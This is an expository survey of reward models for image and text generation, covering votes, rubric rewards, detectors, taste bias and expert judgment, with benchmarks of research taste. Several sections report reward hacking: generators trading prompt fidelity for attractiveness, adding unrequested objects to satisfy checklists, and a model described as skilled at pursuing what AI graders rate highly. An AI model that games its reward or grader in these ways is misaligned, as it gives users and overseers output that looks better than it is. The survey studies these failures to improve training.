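A specification defines what the generator should aim for, using a formula, examples or written criteria. A collection of votes is a specification by example. A better judge reduces reward hacking, which comes from the judge's errors, but a bad specification causes harm even when the judge makes no errors.

Suppose a prompt asks for five herons at dawn, and 70% of voters choose a glowing picture with four herons over a flat one with five. A judge that gives the glowing picture a 70% chance of winning has predicted the votes perfectly, but an image model trained on its scores will draw too few herons. More votes or a larger judge would only make the model repeat this error more reliably.

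A developer can expose hacking by showing new voters pictures from before and after training, because the voters will reject pictures that the judge scores highly. But voters will go on choosing the glowing picture even if the specification is bad, so detecting a bad specification takes a second standard, such as a list of what the prompt asked for.

### Training on votes alone

Ban and colleagues tested how much votes alone can improve a strong generator. They trained FLUX.2-dev with the Arena reward model's score as the only reward, and the result won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini. With PickScore as the reward, it won 46.1%. The reward kept rising in both runs. With the Arena model, the pictures stayed at least as attractive as the original's but matched their prompts less and less well. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single score, because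 an easy gain in looks can offset a missing object.

Ideogram 4 fared much worse, winning only 26.6% of comparisons after training on the Arena model and 33.4% after training on PickScore, even though all its runs included an added reward for correct lettering. Ideogram 4 was the better generator to begin with, so it may have had more quality to lose.

It isn't clear whether this was hacking or a bad specification. Gemini used a list of seven criteria, starting with the match to the prompt, while Arena's visitors have no such list. If visitors would have preferred the prettier, less faithful pictures, their votes give faithfulness too little weight; if not, the reward model predicted their votes wrongly. Nobody knows which they would have preferred, because the only models the team entered in the arena were trained with additional rewards.

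### Checklists and constraints

To remedy this, Ban and colleagues wrote down the missing requirements. They had Gemini 3 Pro turn each of 10,000 training prompts into yes-or-no questions, 18 per prompt on average. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions about each picture, and the reward is the share answered "yes". Researchers call this kind of score a rubric reward.

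One prompt is for a round, ultra-modern logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV, with a space and science theme and no background. Pictures are scored on eight yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the picture is a logo, and five others, such as whether the logo is round, depend on it. If the picture isn't a logo, all six count as "no", so a picture that only shows the name on a plain background scores 2/8. Most of the questions have a fairly clear answer, but one is whether the logo looks sophisticated, which is again a matter of taste.

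The table gives win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev. Each could be off by about 0.025 from the choice of prompts alone.

| Reward used in training | Gemini, Arena model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Checklist only (no preference reward) | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Preference and checklist | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
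| The same, with constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| The same, with constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| The same, with detectors | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two models | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

Neither the votes nor the checklist worked alone. Training on the checklist removed detail, and the result lost to the original nearly two-thirds of the time. Adding the checklist to the Arena model's score raised the Gemini win rate from 0.507 to 0.589. But combining rewards does not always help. An older recipe that used PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, an object detector and a text reader scored only 0.290.

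Combining votes with a checklist also had a fault. A checklist rewards things that are present, so the generator began adding unrequested objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. When one prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the trained model also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

The team therefore wrote a second checklist for things that should be absent. It covers explicit exclusions, the background, the style, and any prominent object that nobody requested. When the team used it on every prompt, it over-corrected, and in one picture a harmless background became a flat white field, so they limited it to prompts that Gemini had classed as strict. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts as strict or not, and agreed with Gemini on 89.5% of them.

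In all four columns, applying the constraints only to strict prompts beat applying them to every prompt, although the difference was almost zero with the Arena model when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The evidence for using constraints at all is weaker, since they clearly improved on the plain combination in only two columns.

### Detectors that can only cancel

Next, Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures on which their best model so far had failed, and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested, garbled text, and it drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They wrote a detector question for each fault. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, but drift is harder to spot, so the vision-language model compares the new picture with one that the original generator made for the same prompt.

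The detectors act on the preference score alone:

p′ = p − d · max(p, 0)

Here p is the picture's preference score, measured in standard deviations from the batch average. The detector result d is 1 if the picture has a fault that matters for its prompt and 0 otherwise. The total reward is p′ plus the checklist score and, for strict prompts, the constraint score, all scaled the same way.

Suppose a café scene has a preference score of 1.2 and a checklist score of 0.3, but the napkin is covered in gibberish. The detector reduces the preference score to p′ = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so the total falls from 1.5 to 0.3. A duller picture with a clean napkin, a preference score of 0.4 and the same checklist score keeps its total of 0.7, and now scores higher. If the gibberish picture had scored −0.5 on preference, max(p, 0) would be 0 and its preference score would stay at −0.5.

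The formula above gives no bonus to a picture in which the detectors find no faults. When the team instead rewarded pictures for passing the detectors, the Gemini win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.526 with the Arena model and from 0.571 to 0.419 with PickScore. A bonus gives the generator one more score to exploit, perhaps by avoiding lettering altogether. Checking whether a fault matters for the prompt raised the win rate from 0.559 to 0.635 with the Arena model but made no difference with PickScore.

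Even so, the detectors did not raise the overall win rate. The model trained with them won more often for faithful content and clean text but less often for composition. Of the 1,000 test prompts, the model trained without detectors clearly lost on 204 and the model trained with them on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. The team therefore took an equal average of the two models' added weights, which needs no further training. The averaged model had the highest win rate in every column. Averaging two saved versions from a single run helped less, with win rates of 0.644 and 0.561 under Gemini, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards.

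### The live result

These win rates are probably a little too high. For each run, the team saved five versions of the model and reported the one with the best Gemini win rate on the same 1,000 prompts. Gemini models also wrote the checklists, sorted the prompts and expanded them before generation, so any Gemini bias could have affected the results at several points. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the final model's win rate was 0.601, compared with 0.660 on the original 1,000. The team did each training run once, tried only two base models, and had no one review the checklist questions for mistakes.

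The arena vote is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Gemini's judgments. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1133 to 1190 after training with preference, checklist and gated constraints, and the averaged model reached 1202. The last 12 points are within the margin of error, so the detectors and the averaging may have added nothing that voters notice. The overall gain corresponds to winning 60% of votes, between GPT-5.4's 57% and Gemini's 66%.

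The recipe also seems fairly easy to copy. The averaged model still reached a Gemini win rate of 0.615 with only 1,000 training prompts and PickScore, which anyone can download. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a similar design at Krea, a company that makes image tools. They too split each prompt into verifiable requirements, and they trained a separate judge to catch extra fingers and malformed limbs.

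### Whose taste a score records

A checklist covers what the prompt asks for. Where the prompt leaves room, taste decides, and the taste belongs to whoever supplied the scores.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is the best-studied case. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's training scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They also ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks and counted how many reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Of the 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, 208 reached it, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Among web pictures the predictor had already selected for training data, those with captions that mention women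 were more likely than average to reach 6.5, while those with captions that mention men or gay people were less likely.

Taylor and colleagues also found that none of the Metropolitan Museum's 13,054 images of Islamic art or 6,191 images of art from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5. This is at least partly due to the type of object rather than cultural bias. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so the predictor evidently gives low scores to photographs of objects wherever they come from.

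A reward model can also score a pleasant image higher when the user has asked for an unpleasant one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for blur, gloom, clashing colours and similar effects. One prompt called for a table setting in an extremely blurry, broken-up image. For that prompt, HPSv3 gave 10.43 to a clean picture of a table and 6.50 to the blurry picture requested. Guo and colleagues don't regard such results as a technical failure, because the reward models are predicting general taste, as their developers intended.

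Xu and colleagues are unusually open about the taste behind Qwen's portrait judge. Its targets include "facial attractiveness", and people scored its training pictures by a rubric meant to capture "the standards of human beauty", which treats beauty as one thing. If the judge marks attractiveness the same way for every prompt, then when a user requests a weather-beaten fisherman of 70 and several pictures fit, training will favour the fisherman with the best skin. The prompt-matching judge would lower the score only if he stopped looking weather-beaten or 70. Voters might well prefer the picture with better skin, so this wouldn't be reward hacking.

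### Ten designers and nine judges

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had ten professional graphic designers, rather than members of the public, compare pairs of posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2. Five of the designers judged each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. The majority's choice counted as the right answer for each pair.

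None of the nine ready-made judges agreed with the designers on more than 55% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. HPSv2.1 did best with 54.3%. PickScore reached 52.2% and the LAION predictor reached 49.9%. Six vision-language models scored between 50.9% and 53.9%, and larger versions of the same model did no better than smaller ones. All nine judges are open models, so the strongest closed ones might do better.

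The order of the pictures was part of the problem. Each vision-language model received every pair in both orders. It chose the same position both times in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues counted each of those pairs as half right. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

The designers also disagreed with each other. Zhu and colleagues compare the judges with a human ceiling of 74.1%, the average share of the five designers who sided with the majority. But each designer's own vote helps to form that majority, and five people tossing coins would reach 69%. The vote splits allow a fairer estimate. The designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and three to two on 46.6%. Now take one designer out and compare that vote with the majority of the other four, counting a tie as half:

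0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

The last factor is low because, when five designers split three to two, comparing one of the three with the other four gives a two–two tie, and comparing one of the two with the other four gives a majority on the other side. So a fellow designer would match the majority about 60% of the time, and the best ready-made judge is roughly 6 points worse than a designer, rather than 20. A small network that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%, about as good as another designer.

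Two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs, roughly as often as two people ranking kinds of sushi in a survey. They agreed most on whether the requested lettering was right and least on colour harmony. Professional training evidently doesn't make designers' tastes consistent enough to serve as ground truth.

### The "AI look"

Many people can recognise an AI picture by its style. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes this "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. Krea (2026) complains that most generators tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice". In 2025, Krea worked with the developer of FLUX on a generator meant to avoid this look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents it as an "opinionated" model.

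According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), mixing different people's tastes produces bland compromises, with simple symmetrical compositions and soft textures, so developers should choose a clear artistic direction and train towards it. Fewer than a million excellent examples were enough for this training.

A reward model that predicts votes perfectly could still give its highest score to a picture that is no user's favorite. Suppose half of all users rate a grainy film photograph 9 out of 10 and a painterly version 3, the other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a smooth, symmetrical version 7. If the ratings act as Bradley–Terry scores, fans of grain choose the smooth picture over the grainy one only 12% of the time, but everyone else does so 98% of the time, which averages 55%. The smooth picture beats the painterly one by the same margin. An accurate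 reward model will therefore score the smooth picture about 0.2 higher than either of the others.

Training then enlarges this small lead. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible generator multiplies each picture's original frequency by e^(score/β) and rescales the total to 100%. Suppose the three styles start out equally common and β is 0.1. The smooth style's frequency then grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 relative to the others, so it makes up 79% of the output even though it is nobody's favourite.

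In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of variety after training an autoregressive image generator on scores for prompt match, quality and realism. In one small version, the share of generated pictures that resembled real ones rose from 81% to 88%, but the share of real pictures that resembled something the generator makes fell from 46% to 34%. In the largest version, the second share fell less, from 54% to 48%.

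Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a language model that expands short prompts before Krea 2 turns them into pictures. Training the language model on picture quality pushed it towards a single safe style, so they added a reward for differences among the pictures made from one prompt. When they reduced that reward over time, the variety soon collapsed, so they had to keep it throughout training.

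Votes are only one cause of the look. Lee and colleagues also blame AI-made pictures in the training data and the aesthetic filters used in pre-training, which can discard deliberate motion blur as a fault. They use quality scores only to drop the worst images.

### Averaged, expert or personal taste

When a user types only "a cat" and the developer knows nothing else about that person, the picture most people like is a sensible guess. Averaging votes also protects against one person's quirks. In each of Zhu and colleagues' two groups, one designer disagreed with the rest on nearly every criterion, and a company that hired a single expert to set its standard could easily pick someone like that.

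Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the designers split into camps with different tastes. Such camps can make majority preferences circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random votes would produce these cycles on 21% of prompts, but the designers' votes produced them on only 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The team concludes that the designers share one weak ordering with personal noise on top, which would suit an averaged judge. But the test can miss a minority camp, because if three designers belong to one camp and two to another, the three decide every comparison and no cycle appears.

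Catering to average taste can give every user a worse result than catering to their own. In the example with the three styles, a generator that knew each user's preference would earn a 9 every time instead of a 7. Guo and colleagues accept general taste as a default but argue that an explicit request should override it. Ban and colleagues' constraints for strict prompts are a crude step in that direction. Taylor and colleagues go further and want developers to describe what different groups value instead of prescribing one standard of beauty.

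Some people prefer to rely on expert taste. UC Santa Barbara describes a benchmark built on more than 13,000 expert judgments and over 2,000 hours of commissioned critiques. Experts can name faults that the public overlooks, but the ten designers' disagreements suggest that choosing the experts would be a large part of the specification. Krea makes that choice openly, and has a commercial reason to argue for it. Instead of a large crowd, it uses a small group inside the company who know how the model tends to behave. They supply all the human comparisons, and Krea trains its aesthetic judge on preference data that includes those comparisons.

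Krea 2 also lets users supply reference pictures, mix their styles and set how strongly each one counts. Someone who loves film grain can ask for it, even if most voters would choose a smoother picture.

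## Writing and professional work: the same methods applied to text

As with images, no program can settle whether a story, a legal memo or advice to a patient is good, although someone could check individual facts in the text. Developers therefore use a judge here too, usually a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions. The judge either scores a text against criteria or compares it with another text.

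### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 scientific ones. For each question, a stronger model received a reference answer and wrote a rubric of seven or more criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini marked 16 answers to each question. In one version it decides whether each criterion j is met (cⱼ = 1) or not (cⱼ = 0), and the reward is

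r = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weight w is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.

One question is about a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a bicarbonate dose of 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that did the arithmetic correctly but recommended all 780 units could still earn 2.4 of the 5.3 points, a reward of 0.45. That reward does little harm if some of the other 15 answers recommend the safe dose, because those score higher and training favours them.

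In the other version, the judge receives the whole rubric but gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than adding up the points. The team tested several training methods on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The rubric rows all use the single rating.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
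| Rating from 1 to 10, no other help | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rating with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the benefit came from having a good answer to compare with. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also reports that reference answers from leading models make weaker judges substantially more accurate.

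HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, so it favours a model trained on rubrics. The team's main experiments also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. They showed a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench over plain ratings. The science result, on GPQA-Diamond, is smaller but more trustworthy because that test consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The relative gain there was up to 7%, which would take a model from 35% to about 37%.

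The details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at guessing which mistakes to warn against. The rubrics can also contain errors. One science question asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and its rubric gives credit for explaining how immulcifiers work.

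Rubrics have since spread to tasks that do have a checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use in mathematics to penalise bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Developers can also write criteria after an agent has finished its work. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, Brown (2026), a researcher at the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes having models review the work once later events have shown which step was wrong, then turning the findings into rubric questions for the next round.

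### Matches against fixed references

Criteria for a good joke are hard to write, and a judge's ratings of jokes from 1 to 10 tend to be noisy. *Tournament Style RL* describes a method that uses only comparisons. Before training, the developers collect a small set of reference answers, from poor to excellent, and rank them. During training, a judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the new answer wins.

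If a new story beats five of eight references, its reward is 5/8. One wrong verdict changes the reward by only 1/8. The references stay the same throughout training, so rewards from the beginning and end are roughly comparable.

The paper's summary gives stories, jokes, supportive advice and web pages as examples of suitable tasks. It reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed, but it does not give the size of the gain. The method probably needs its best references to be good, because once the model beats all eight references every time, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the model cannot learn any more from the rewards.

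*ArenaRL* (2026) avoids that limit by comparing the model's own answers with each other. Among N answers, the one ranked k places below the winner gets a reward of 1 − k/(N − 1). The ranking always produces different rewards to train on, but a near-tie counts as much as a clear win, as with Pref-GRPO's win rates for pictures. On a travel-planning benchmark, the project page from Tongyi, an Alibaba AI group, lists a win rate of 32.5% after training with a seeded knockout tournament and 27.8% after comparing every answer with a single anchor. The knockout needs twice as many comparisons. *Tournament Style RL* uses several references instead of one anchor, so it might do better than the 27.8% figure suggests.

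### Rubrics and comparisons in legal work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric scoring and pairwise comparison with 51 practising lawyers on the same 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents and was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

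| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level document came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, per task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The gap in the second row looks very large because pooling many judgments magnifies a small difference in accuracy. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, but if each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time.

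Documents written to instructions for different quality levels got the same mark on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time, so the rubrics evidently didn't cover most of what the instructions had changed. That may be because depth and nuance are hard to put into criteria, or because these rubrics had a different purpose. The label "excellent" means only that the instructions asked for excellent work, although one lawyer with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic.

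Length is the larger problem. The documents meant to be better were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-level documents to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Subtracting that share would leave comparisons right about 56% of the time, hardly better than rubrics. The subtraction isn't quite fair, because a longer memo can also meet more criteria, and in law the better memo may have to be longer to cover the exceptions. Still, the case for comparisons is much weaker than it appears from the figures of 0.908 and 0.150.

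Guha also uses comparisons in *LegalBench2*, arguing that legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which work is better. The benchmark ranks responses by the preferences of several attorneys, and one proposed use is a separate leaderboard for each attorney. The project page gives the example of two summaries of a court ruling. One states the holding accurately but buries it under procedural history, while the other puts it first and explains the ruling's scope. A rubric that only checked whether the holding was correct would score them equally.

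*LegalRewardBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses rubrics to keep preferences stable and auditable. A model or a rule scores the responses, the developers keep pairs with clearly different scores, and a person checks each pair against the rubric. This makes the labels more consistent, but it drops the pairs that differ only in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

The two methods can also be combined. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for research reports. The model was trained on more than 5,000 pairs of reports, partly on whether its rubrics favoured the report that people preferred. This keeps the explanations a rubric provides while using human choices to decide which criteria matter.

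### When people check the gain

Most papers on training language models to write measure the gain with another model. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also reports a human comparison. It describes a model with eight billion weights that writes long research reports and was trained with rubrics built on collected evidence. The paper reports gains on three benchmarks, each scored by a judge not used in training. Three people with research experience then compared the model's reports blind with those of DR Tulu-8B, a similar model. Over 30 pairs, the new model had 12 wins, 10 ties and 8 losses. If the two models were equally good, the new one would still win at least 12 of the 20 decided pairs about a quarter of the time, so the human result is compatible with no overall improvement.

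*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to both write and judge sections of academic papers. The models preferred model-written sections to the published human ones, both in direct comparisons and when using model-written rubrics. The team then adjusted the rubrics on a training set of good human sections. The human sections ranked first under the new rubrics, including on papers outside the training set.

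The team assumed that the human sections were better, which is plausible for good published papers but not always true of experts' writing. In Salinas (2026), 16 US law professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of short answers to students' questions about contracts, and preferred the models' answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of the professors' own. So when a model judge prefers a model's text, it may be right. The adjusted rubrics for academic writing might also measure a human style instead of quality, and blind ratings by researchers would help settle that.

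Model judges can agree well with people. In the contracts study, a separate language model could reliably stand in for the professors when rating additional models. The answers were short and the professors shared professional standards, which probably made judging easier. For fiction, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found that the best ready-made judge agreed with people's preferences between stories 73% of the time. For the legal documents, the rank correlation between the lawyers' ordering and GPT-5.4's was only 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better, at 0.611 and 0.242.

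People don't agree perfectly either. Individual lawyers matched the majority of their colleagues in 66% of comparisons, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) cites 68% agreement between annotators of research reports. Both figures are close to the 65% agreement between two annotators of images in the ImageReward data, even though the lawyers were specialists.

### Length, familiar style and confidence

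A bias towards length could explain some of these disagreements, since a judge may mistake a long, well-organised report for a thorough one. But *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) attributes only 7.7% of judges' errors on research reports to length and structure. In 63.5%, the judge relied on qualities that had little to do with the rubric. Controlling for length would evidently leave many errors uncorrected. The lawyers' results also suggest that people may share the bias towards length, so replacing the model with a person might not remove it.

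Familiar style is a more likely explanation for the academic sections. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that model judges score predictable text higher than people do and favour answers from related models. Text written by one language model tends to be predictable to another, so it would have an advantage over an expert's more unusual prose.

The paper also tests whether post-training causes this preference by following OLMo-2, an open family of language models, through four stages of training. The models' own writing became more predictable, but when they acted as judges, their preference for predictable writing barely changed. If that holds for other families, using an earlier version of a model as the judge would not help much.

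Training on such a judge can still narrow a writing model's style. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that stories became more alike in style during training, whether or not the judge reasoned before judging. The study's reference judge was also a language model trained on Reddit votes, and the paper warns that agreement between judges would not show that people find the stories good.

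Confidence is harder to separate from quality. The instructions for the legal documents listed a willingness to take positions as one of six qualities, so a bolder memo counted as a better one by design. Clients often want a bold memo, but a judge that rewards a firm tone will also reward mistakes stated firmly, much as the judge in the maze experiment rewarded smooth motion along a wrong path.

### Slow reading and hidden errors

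A viewer can compare two pictures in seconds, but the 3,069 judgments in JudgmentBench took 242 hours, which Yang and colleagues value at about $48,500. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. At that rate, matching the 5.6 million Arena votes behind the picture reward model would take about 179,000 hours and cost over $22 million, even at $125 an hour, the lower of the team's two rates for lawyers' time. That median is also short for comparing two legal documents, and the team acknowledges that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer one.

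Errors are also harder to notice in text. Most people can spot a sixth finger in an image without training, but someone who doesn't know the safe dose of bicarbonate can't tell from the prose that 780 units is wrong. A confident, well-organised answer containing such an error may still get a high score from people and model judges. Rubrics based on reference answers can catch these errors if the references are correct. *DEEPRUBRIC* applies the same idea to long reports with evidence-based rubrics, and its human raters preferred the trained model most clearly on factual and evidential support.

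## Research judgment: how it is measured and trained

Research judgment, also called research taste, is the ability to tell which research questions, proposals and results are worth pursuing or believing. Judging a proposal is harder than judging a legal memo or a picture, because a proposal's value depends on research that hasn't been done yet. Its worst fault may show up only after months of experiments, and nobody finds out what most rejected proposals would have produced.

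*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) divides research taste into two parts. Strategic taste covers choosing a problem that matters and noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste covers designing an experiment that can distinguish between two explanations and interpreting ambiguous results. Both differ from the ability to carry out experiments, since an AI agent that writes flawless code can still spend a month's computing budget on an unimportant question.

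Research judgment also differs from predicting citations, the references that later papers make to a piece of work. A paper may collect citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, while a careful study showing that a popular method doesn't work may get few. Researchers still often use citations as a stand-in for judgment, because millions of them are freely available and the alternative, asking experts, is slow.

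### Asking experts about AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of research judgment in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. A model reads two research proposals and has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The benchmark is unrelated to the graphic designers' dataset of the same name.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team started with 93 real proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, and asked the model what question might have led to each. One question was why defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The team kept 45 questions, including some it had written itself. Opus brainstormed about 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of automatic grading, with some human review,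 cut these to 135 in total.

Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (comparable to a full-time safety researcher's proposal). Four researchers scored the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

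Baig and colleagues compared a preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair to find out whether it reflected more than one person's opinion. The table shows how often the preferences matched; guessing would give 50%.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

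The headline improvement in agreement, from 53% to 68%, comes from comparing all judgments before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all judgments, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, perhaps because talking brings two people closer to each other but not necessarily to the other pair. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on about 70 comparisons, so the rise could be luck. The safest conclusion is that researchers' judgments tend to match those of other researchers when they feel sure after discussion, which they did in fewer than a fifth of cases.

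The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search could resolve these disagreements. Experiments could in principle settle the 23% of cases where they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, but not the 21% where they weighted importance, novelty and ease of execution differently.

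For the final benchmark, the team kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. The two proposals could come from different questions. The team limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew one outsider's score at random for each proposal and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where the same outsider had scored both, they report 83% agreement. Both figures apply to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. Agreement would presumably be much lower for proposals of similar quality.

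### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none was clearly distinguishable from guessing. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

The top score deserves extra caution because it is the highest of 19. On 92 pairs, a guessing model's score has a standard error of 5.2 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 has some further evidence in its favour. When it reasoned for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. But these tests all used the same 92 pairs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

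Fable 5 also did much better when the two proposals answered different questions. It got 69% of those 74 pairs right. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, and guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The scoring instructions tell readers not to dwell on how well a proposal answers its question, yet 42% of the models' explanations on the same-question pairs rested mainly on the question, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to set the question aside, which is a narrower problem than poor judgment of research.

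The way the team selected the proposals may also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had already graded the candidates and dropped those it rated poorly, so the remaining proposals differed mostly in ways that Opus had missed or couldn't rank. Other models may well have trouble with the same differences. They would probably do better on an unfiltered set that still contained the obviously bad ideas.

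Critics have also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and another 60 minutes for discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models averaged at most a few thousand words of reasoning. Someone deciding how to spend four months would read the related papers and question the proposer. The test therefore measures quick impressions, and we don't know how much either group would improve with a week and access to the literature.

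The comparison is also not quite equal, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models hadn't. A fairer conclusion is that models do worse than researchers who have had such a discussion. Most of the models tested gained little from extra reasoning, which weakens the plausible argument that a reasoning model doesn't need a partner because it can argue both sides by itself. Nobody has reported how the models would do after a real debate.

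Strength at other tasks doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, performed near chance here. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reviews a newer OpenAI model and describes it as having "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom", and as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. The review gives one person's impression of the model in general use and did not test its research judgment.

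### Citations as votes

The TASTE project produced 92 test pairs, far too few to train a judge. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead treat citations as votes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had far more citations than the other.

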